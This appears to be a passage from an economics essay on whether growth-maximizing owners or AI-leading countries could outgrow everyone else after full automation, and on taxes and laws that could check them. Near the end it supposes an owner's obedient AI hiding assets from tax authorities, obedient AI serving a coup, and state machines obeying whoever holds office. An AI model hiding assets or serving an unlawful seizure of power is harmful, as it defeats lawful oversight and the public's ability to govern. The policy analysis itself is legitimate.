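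Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is output at the start, Y(t) is output after t years, and k determines how strongly growth depends on size.

Suppose one country begins with twice the output of another, and at first the larger grows by 5 per cent a year and the smaller by 2.5 per cent. The larger country has three times as much output as the smaller after ten years and 11 times as much after 18. The equation gives it infinite output in year 20, so it can describe only a period of acceleration before physical limits slow growth.

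The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if it stood alone, the countries producing the rest could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to pull ahead of everyone else. Forethought notes that Britain's share rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution and estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

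Under more modest forecasts, the United States would not get that far. In a RAND growth model covering 2025 to 2045, embracing AI agents could raise an economy's annual growth by 3.8 percentage points. If the United States kept that advantage over all other countries for 20 years, its share of world output would rise from 25 to about 41 per cent.

A leading country would also have to give up some trade at first. No country can make advanced chips alone, for example, because essential steps take place in several countries. Forethought thinks a country might still accept a temporary loss, since an economy that doubled every year would soon recover it.

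The most serious obstacle to a leading country outgrowing the rest is that other countries can copy new technology more cheaply than the leader can invent it. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 built on training methods that American companies had developed. AI companies would also want to sell their services to factories abroad that already have machines and workers. If those factories were in Germany, for example, the robots they produced would be there too. Forethought concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

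A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects secrets to become easier to keep once AIs do the research, because human employees would no longer know any secrets to leak. Even a small nation with a long enough lead could then outgrow everyone else, unless others attacked it or cut off its trade. This argument is stronger if every AI obeys, because a faithful AI would not leak its owner's secrets. But a rival could still learn some secrets by buying a robot and taking it apart.

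The historical evidence is mixed. Japan and China caught up quickly by adopting existing technology, but available knowledge doesn't help a country much if it can't put that knowledge to use. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* reports that Mali's income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today.

Members of a winning bloc might also fear one another. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them shut out the other 49, then 26 of the winners could later shut out the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to shut anyone out in the first place. A shared ideology or an enforceable promise could overcome their fears, and a single national government could forbid part of its economy from breaking away.

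If one country prevailed by outgrowing the rest, selection would favour whichever country had both a large economy and control over its technology. It would favour low spending on citizens only if the leading contenders were so close in size that the resulting difference in investment decided who got ahead.

### Would autocracies grow faster than democracies?

Forethought has also discussed with Trammell whether autocracies could outgrow democracies after AI can do all human work. One clear advantage is that an autocrat can hold down his people's consumption without facing an election. He can also forbid profitable exports that would help rivals catch up. Forethought suggests that a small group could stage a coup in the United States and use obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy. Such a group could block the spread of technology more easily than an elected government,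 which must answer to exporters and voters.

An autocrat may spend what he takes from his people on palaces, favours for supporters or surveillance of possible rivals instead of investing it. Obedient AI would reduce his need to buy loyalty, but he might still spend on palaces. A democracy can also invest heavily if its private owners choose to save, however much its voters spend through the government.

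Gennaioli and Voth's model gives democracies another advantage, because rulers who accept limits on their power meet less resistance when they centralize taxes. In early modern Europe, stronger states often had stronger legal limits on their rulers. An autocrat with an obedient police force might be able to ignore that resistance, so this advantage could disappear. I expect a government's particular policies to matter more than whether it is a democracy or an autocracy. A government that reinvests will outgrow one that spends instead, whichever of the two is the democracy.

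### Rivalry between the United States and China

The United States already treats AI as a contest with China. The White House titled its July 2025 action plan *Winning the Race*, and the plan combined tighter enforcement of controls on advanced chips with efforts to sell American AI to allies. Forethought thinks the most likely way for a bloc to outgrow its authoritarian rivals is for the United States and its allies to extend chip controls.

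Chip controls that kept a country a year behind its rival would do it little harm if both economies grew slowly, but if output doubled every year, the country would have only half its rival's output. Governments that expect fast growth therefore have a strong reason to impose these controls, and their rivals have an equally strong reason to build their own chips.

Assadi identifies three safeguards that could remove some of the pressure to neglect citizens: a world government, a strong defence, and an agreement between states. If the United States and China each promised to spend the same fraction of output on their people, neither would fall behind because of that spending. Inspectors could check the spending fairly easily, since millions of citizens would know whether the money had arrived. Each country's total output would be much harder to verify, especially if some of its factories were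 hidden or in space.

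## Can a majority tax, regulate or expropriate growth maximizers?

A law can stop owners under one government from outgrowing one another, whereas states would need a treaty. A majority of voters can pass such a law even if growth maximizers own most of the wealth. To hold shares of wealth steady, the law would have to cancel the advantage that growth maximizers gain by spending nothing.

If a growth maximizer and another owner earn the same return, their wealth grows at the same rate only if tax takes from him each year the same fraction of his wealth that she spends of hers. If she spends a fifth of her income, that fraction is 1 per cent at a return of 5 per cent, and 20 per cent at a return of 100 per cent. The table shows how much each measure would have to take from the growth maximizer, beyond anything she pays, to equalize their growth.

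| Measure | At a 5% return | At a 100% return |
|---|---|---|
| Annual wealth tax | 1% of wealth | 20% of wealth |
| Tax on all investment income | 20% of income | 20% of income |
| Inheritance tax, once every 30 years | 26% of the estate | 99.8% of the estate |
| Legal minimum on spending | 1% of wealth a year | 20% of wealth a year |
| Flat tax on consumption | No rate is enough | No rate is enough |

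### Taxes on wealth and income

Piketty's main proposal was a high, progressive tax on capital. Trammell and Patel think that after full automation, a worldwide tax of this kind would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme.

A tax on everyone's wealth can limit growth maximizers' share without singling them out, provided the state shares out the revenue. Suppose growth maximizers are 1 per cent of the population and everyone else spends a fifth of their investment income. The state taxes all wealth at 1 per cent a year and divides the money equally. At a return of 5 per cent, growth maximizers end up with about 10 per cent of all wealth. At a return of 100 per cent, they end up with about 95 per cent, and the state would need a 20 per cent tax to keep their share to 10 per cent.

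A tax on investment income adjusts automatically to the rate of return, because a 20% tax on income takes a larger share of wealth when returns are high. But governments generally tax a rise in the value of shares only when the owner sells them, and a growth maximizer never has to sell. The tax would have to cover his unrealized gains, so someone would have to value his private companies every year.

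Another difficulty is that progressive rates depend on the size of a fortune, and the tax office can't see what the fortune is for. A foundation saving to build hospitals would pay as much as an equally rich growth maximizer. The growth maximizer could also avoid the higher rates by dividing his money among a thousand trusts, each just below the threshold, and giving them all the same instruction. Progressive rates therefore limit how much any one owner can hold, but they limit the total wealth invested to maximize growth only if the state can tell which owners act together.

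### Why a flat consumption tax fails

Suppose a consumption tax adds 50 per cent to the price of everything. An owner who spends £150 buys £100 worth of goods and pays £50 in tax, a third of what she spent. If she waits until her money has doubled before spending it, the tax is still a third of her spending, so it gives her no reason to spend earlier or later. Trammell and Patel note that the tax causes no inefficiency if output grows in proportion to capital and the state returns the revenue in equal payments.

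The same feature keeps the tax from preventing concentration. It takes an equal fraction from everyone who eventually spends their wealth, so it doesn't change their relative positions, and an owner who never spends pays nothing. The equal payments help poorer owners at first. But the revenue depends on consumption, so as growth maximizers come to own more of the economy, the payments shrink relative to their fortunes. Trammell and Patel find that capital becomes completely concentrated in the long run. To prevent this, a tax must take a larger fraction of larger fortunes, measured by the present value of each owner's future taxes.

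A progressive consumption tax could reach people who mean to spend their money one day, though they might wait for a government that lowers the rate. But it would miss growth maximizers, because economists usually defend such taxes on the grounds that every pound invested is eventually consumed, and growth maximizers keep reinvesting theirs.

The economist Tom Holden, whose objection Zvi reports, replies that only inequality in consumption matters. That is reasonable for goods like dinners and holidays, but less so if a fortune gives its owner power before he consumes any of it. A newspaper or a fleet of armed drones, for example, may count as an investment rather than consumption.

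### Inheritance, land and compulsory spending

Trammell and Patel particularly favour taxing large inheritances. People seem to care less about money for their heirs than for themselves, and they leave much of their bequests only because they die sooner than they planned. A tax on bequests should therefore do less to discourage saving than a tax on the living. Trammell and Patel would also subsidize small inheritances, perhaps starting with a payment to every newborn.

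Zvi objects that in a world this advanced, the very rich may not die. Trusts and firms can already last indefinitely. Even if owners did die on schedule, 30 years between payments would be too long in a fast-growing economy, where growth maximizers could go from owning 1 per cent of all wealth to owning half of it in 23 years.

Taxes on land and other natural resources avoid two common objections to taxing capital, because landlords can't move their land abroad and taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it. But if an acre earns £100 a year, nobody will want to own it if the tax is £150. A state can therefore raise no more than natural resources earn, which is about 5 per cent of the world's income at present. In practice it would raise less, since it is hard to separate the value of a field from the value of its irrigation system.

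A tax that takes a fixed fraction of income wouldn't stop growth maximizers from gaining a larger share of wealth, but it could make their gains matter less. Suppose a state collects 5 per cent of all income every year and spends it on health, schools and music. Even if growth maximizers came to own everything else, human ends would still receive 5 per cent of a growing total for as long as the state kept collecting. Selection would change who pays the tax, but not the fraction of income that goes to human ends. Zvi argues that in an economy that rich, a very small tax would let everyone alive today live in enormous comfort.

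A legal minimum on spending would limit saving directly. American foundations already face one, and Trammell and Patel suggest extending it to individuals. If the state confiscated any shortfall in an owner's spending, the rule would amount to a 100 per cent tax on saving above a certain level, though politicians could avoid calling it a tax.

It is hard to define what counts as spending. An owner could pay for research that improves his robots and report it as consumption. Zvi expects that owners who have nothing more they want to buy would instead destroy resources on a vast scale to comply. An owner who must spend a fifth of his wealth each year could also spend it all on monuments to himself, so the rule would slow growth maximizers without necessarily funding services for other people, such as nursing.

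Other regulations would narrow differences in returns. Trammell and Patel suggest letting banks invest small deposits more freely and pushing fast-growing firms to sell shares to the public. They also mention a 2025 proposal by Bostrom to merge the leading AI projects into a few publicly traded companies, or perhaps a monopoly, that governments would regulate like utilities. Small investors could buy into such companies, but they would still fall behind if they spent more than growth maximizers did.

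### Public ownership

Trammell and Patel argue that if the state isn't going to keep private capital widely dispersed, it might as well own all the capital and share the income equally. AI managers could run competing firms and respond to prices, while people received cash and decided what to buy, so the state wouldn't have to plan the whole economy. State ownership would end selection among private owners within the country, but it would also leave a single owner, whose instructions would come from whoever controlled the government.

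Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a partial version in June 2026. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026) describes a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies, which would go into a public fund. McNeal's *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (2026) reports that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion and that a first dividend of 5 per cent would give each American about $1,000. An independent commission would manage the fund and could block company decisions that hurt the public.

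A single transfer changes owners' starting wealth but not their growth rates. If the fund paid out 5 per cent of its assets every year, its wealth would halve every 14 years relative to that of an owner who reinvested everything. The commission's power to block decisions might last longer than the fund's share of the economy, since that power wouldn't depend on how fast the fund grew.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson suggests giving the capital to individuals. The state would tax AI, give everyone some of the money, require them to invest it and let them withdraw only the interest. People would then have an income that didn't depend on new redistribution each year.

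The plan protects people from poverty better than it protects their share of wealth. Someone who withdraws all her interest never adds to her capital, so her relative wealth halves every 14 years at a return of 5 per cent and about every eight months at 100 per cent. If she has £10,000 and returns later fall from 100 to 4 per cent, her income drops from £10,000 a year to £400. A law that made her reinvest four-fifths of the interest would protect her better, though she would have less to live on at first.

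### What would these taxes cost?

Taxing saving would reduce growth more after full automation than it does now. Growth in rich countries today depends mainly on better technology, so a lower saving rate makes them poorer without permanently slowing their growth. If machines can build more machines without workers, the growth rate itself depends on how much people save.

Under Ramsey's rule, for example, owners with a γ of 1.35, a discount rate of 3 per cent and a return of 100 per cent increase their wealth by 72 per cent a year without tax. A 20 per cent tax on investment income reduces that to 57 per cent if the state doesn't invest the revenue. After ten years, the economy is less than a quarter of the size it would have been without the tax. Everyone in it is still far richer than at the start, but a rival country without the tax may be four times as strong.

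A tax wouldn't make growth maximizers choose to save less, because they have no wish to consume. The state would take money that they would have invested. If it invested that money itself, growth need not slow, but if it spent the money on schools, it would give up some growth to fund them.

Albrecht warns that workers could end up paying the tax. Suppose savers insist on 4 per cent after tax. With a 20 per cent tax, an investment has to earn 5 per cent before tax, so nobody builds a factory that would earn 4.5. Workers have fewer machines to use, and their wages fall. A worldwide tax wouldn't solve this, because owners can avoid it by spending their money instead of moving it abroad. The easier it is to replace workers with machines, the more the stock of capital shrinks.

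Albrecht's argument applies to the years before full automation, while people still have wages to lose. It also assumes that savers stop saving when returns fall, which growth maximizers would not do. Even so, it is a good reason to be careful about taxing capital heavily in the near future. Albrecht notes that a state could still tax consumption or land.

### Can capital escape?

Trammell and Patel regard capital mobility as the main practical obstacle. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its tax. He can't easily move a power station, but he can put all his new investment in the other country. He would have twice as much capital there after around a decade at a return of 5 per cent, or in less than a year at 100 per cent.

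Equipment that wears out quickly speeds this up. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that the chips used for AI lose 30 per cent of their value a year. If he stopped replacing them, his taxable stock of chips would lose half its value in about two years.

Full automation would also open up places that investors now avoid. A factory without workers could stand in a desert, on a ship in international waters or in orbit. Today's tax havens have small economies because they have few people, so large countries can punish them without much harm to themselves. In 2010 the United States threatened a 30 per cent tax on payments to foreign banks that failed to report their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. A fully automated haven might outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it.

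A country can reduce the problem by taxing its residents on everything they own, wherever it is. Moving a factory abroad then saves no tax, so an owner has to emigrate to avoid it. Trusts and people who want only a larger fortune have no attachment to a place, while owners who look after an elderly parent or love their town are the least likely to leave. A tax that people can avoid by emigrating could therefore fall hardest on human-centred owners and strengthen selection against them.

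Evidence on how many rich people would leave is thin. Zvi's rule of thumb is that high income taxes drive some people away but most put up with them, while people who face wealth taxes flee with their capital. He gives no figures for either claim, and he admits that technology investors have often threatened to leave California and mostly stayed. Many countries tax capital less than wages, which suggests that governments at least fear flight.

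More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15 per cent on the profits of large multinational companies, but in 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt American groups from its main rules. The tax also covers companies' profits, not their owners' wealth. It takes the same fraction whether shareholders spend their dividends or reinvest them, so it would not close the gap between those who spend and those who reinvest even if every country took part.

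Trammell and Patel have a tenuous hope, in their own estimation, that AI could detect cheating and make threats to punish it credible. Zvi thinks powerful states could impose controls on capital and force weaker ones to comply. He is probably right as long as a few states are much stronger than any haven. A haven that grew rapidly for years could catch up with them, which is a reason to set up the controls before then.

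### What have voters and parliaments done?

Hungary's parliament adopted a wealth tax on 24 November 2026 by 134 votes to 49. People will pay 1 per cent a year on net wealth above a billion forints, and 1.5 per cent on the part of the taxable amount above 99 billion (Ancsy 2026, *Egymilliárd forint felett vagyonadót kell fizetni jövőre*). Residents owe the tax on foreign assets too. The government expects it to affect about 15,000 people and raise 200 billion forints a year (Bódog 2026, *Elfogadták a még a Tiszán belül is vitatott vagyonadóról szóló törvényt*).

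A fortune of 200 billion forints would lose about 1.2 per cent a year to the tax, slightly more than the one point needed at a return of 5 per cent but far less than the 20 points needed at a return of 100 per cent. Euronews' *Hungarian minister backs wealth tax despite business concerns* (2026) reports that the economy minister dismissed fears of capital flight, while businesses and opposition politicians warned of it. Owners make their first payments by the end of August 2027, so it is too early to know whether capital will leave.

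France decided against a similar tax, a minimum tax on the largest fortunes that followed a plan by the economist Gabriel Zucman. The National Assembly rejected it in October 2026 (Boursorama, *Budget : l'Assemblée rejette la taxe Zucman sur les "ultrariches"*, 2026), and in November the Senate again voted down a 2 per cent version (Jacquot, *Budget 2027 : le Sénat écarte à nouveau la taxe Zucman*, 2026).

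About 52 per cent of California voters rejected Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5 per cent on billionaires' wealth. Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans the state from taxing financial assets in future. ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) reports that only another popular vote can lift the ban. The rejected tax would have taken about a year's growth from a growth maximizer with a return of 5 per cent, and about 19 days' growth from one with a return of 100 per cent.

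Voters were much more willing to approve taxes on high incomes. In the same elections, Washington kept a 9.9 per cent tax on household income above $1 million, Colorado adopted higher rates for high earners, and California extended an existing tax on incomes above $371,000. Such taxes can raise a lot of money from people with large salaries, but they take little from an owner whose companies pay no dividends and who never sells shares.

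Some American politicians would rather tax AI itself. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) lists proposals ranging from a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, to a tax on the energy that data centres use. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill that would spend the revenue on housing, infrastructure, child care and care for the elderly. These taxes would lower the return on AI for every owner, so they would leave the difference between spenders and reinvestors about as large as before, and their value would come from what the state buys with the revenue.

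### Would the majority still have the power to act?

All of these measures need a government that can make rich owners pay. Trammell and Patel summarize a well-known argument that full automation would undermine such governments. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson link the spread of democracy to industrialization, which gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could easily organize. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, concludes that if AI takes away people's economic power, they will lose their political power too.

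One response would be to steer technology so that production always needs workers. Trammell and Patel consider this hopeless because, as long as wages keep rising with the economy, somebody will eventually profit by building a machine that replaces workers.

They rely instead on ordinary people's ability to disrupt the economy. Today it would be illegal for a worker to threaten to release a virus unless the rich paid him $100,000 a year, but they point out that which threats the law permits is a political choice. Kulveit, who also has doubts about biological threats, replies in a comment that police with AI could spot dissent before it turned into revolt.

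Kulveit's reply seems stronger, at least when the government has already stopped listening to voters. Disruption is also a poor way to collect taxes, because people can use it to make the rich pay once but not to audit them every year.

A better source of power would be a state with its own obedient AI. If the machines that audit owners and seize unpaid taxes follow the law, voters need only win elections, without having to strike or fight. Trammell and Patel add that redistribution should become easier in some ways, since the state would no longer have to reward hard work, and people tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages.

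But obedience would help both sides. The growth maximizer's AI would search for every loophole, and it would hide his assets if he told it to. One commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* expects taxing machines to be as hard as taxing corporations, because they could blur the lines between consumption, trade, employment and investment. The state could require every AI to report its owner's assets truthfully, but an AI that did so against its owner's wishes would no longer be fully obedient.

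The greater danger is that the state's machines will obey whoever holds office, even if that person ignores the voters. A legislature could try to prevent this by ordering the machines to refuse commands from a government that cancels an election, and by requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone changes that order. Davidson suggests giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests, which would help citizens notice an attempt to remove such safeguards. These measures would be of little use if one person already controlled the machines.

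Zvi expects that if democratic control survived, voters would redistribute wealth on a huge scale and might confiscate the largest fortunes. He doubts it would survive, because voters would have neither economic nor military power. People without capital would then depend on charity. He thinks supporting them would cost little compared with total wealth, but adds that public support for a generous welfare state already seems to be shrinking.

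Unlike a tax, which must be enforced every year, confiscation has to succeed only once. But it takes away fortunes without changing anyone's habits, so growth maximizers would start to pull ahead again unless the state also took away their right to accumulate wealth. Owners who expect confiscation can also prepare for it. Trammell and Patel advise investors who fear a local tax or shock to choose capital they can move. Owners who had followed that advice, or had paid for their own defences, would lose least in a seizure.

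### When would it have to act?

Davidson thinks much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait. An AI takeover or a coup might be irreversible by the time anyone noticed it, but a slow loss of influence would give people time to understand the problem, and they would have better AI to help them solve it.

The faster wealth grows, the less time a majority would have to act. If a parliament waits one four-year term while everyone else spends a fifth of their income, growth maximizers' wealth relative to others' rises by about 4 per cent at a return of 5 per cent. At a return of 100 per cent, it more than doubles. Ordinary administrative delays would also weaken a tax. Hungary assesses wealth on 31 December and collects the first payment eight months later. At a return of 100 per cent, a fortune would almost double in that time, so a 1 per cent tax on its assessed value would take only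 about half a per cent of the fortune when paid.

Albrecht's argument favors waiting to tax capital, because the tax does the least harm to workers once they have no wages to lose. But according to the argument about democracy, workers may have lost the power to demand the tax by then. A legislature could try to address both concerns by passing a law now that takes effect later, such as a tax on investment income whose rate rises with capital's share of national income. Later governments could repeal the law, but they would have to do so openly.

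Any limits on owners who leave the solar system would also have to be in their machines' instructions before departure. Zvi asks how anyone would collect a tax on a galaxy when messages take thousands or millions of years to arrive and moving goods home would use enormous amounts of energy.

### Does selection act on voters too?

Owners who would lose from a tax have a strong incentive to influence the people who decide on it. Hwang (2026), in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*, reports that opponents of Proposition 40 outspent its supporters by more than ten to one. The union behind the measure expected it to raise $100 billion, so the campaign against it cost less than half a per cent of that sum.

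The money may not have decided the result. Governor Gavin Newsom and several of the union's usual allies also opposed the tax, and research on American elections has often found that campaign spending changes few votes. But politicians who need money to compete have a reason to avoid offending the richest people, and that reason gets stronger as fortunes grow. Countries face similar pressure if those with low taxes attract capital and gain strength. Selection could then favour governments that leave growth maximizers alone, even if most voters everywhere would prefer to tax them.

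A majority that succeeded in limiting inequality would change what selection favours. Trammell and Patel point out that if a law permanently capped the ratio between the highest income and the typical one, selection could favour the people with the most children. Today a large family has to divide its inheritance and education spending among more children. If the state guaranteed each child an equal income, a group that doubled its numbers would also double its income and its votes.

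This could happen within a few generations. Suppose 1 per cent of the population averages nine children per woman, as the Hutterites have, while everyone else averages two. If all the children follow their parents' example, the group outnumbers everyone else after a little over three generations.

Technology could make the number of people claiming public payments grow much faster. A commenter on Davidson's essay imagines people claiming payments for beings that are human only in law, such as frozen embryos attached to AI minds. Davidson answers that it would be cheap to support everyone now alive and to limit each person to eight children, with stricter limits later. A majority that wanted to keep equal payments would therefore have to regulate who counts as a person and how many new people its own members may each create.
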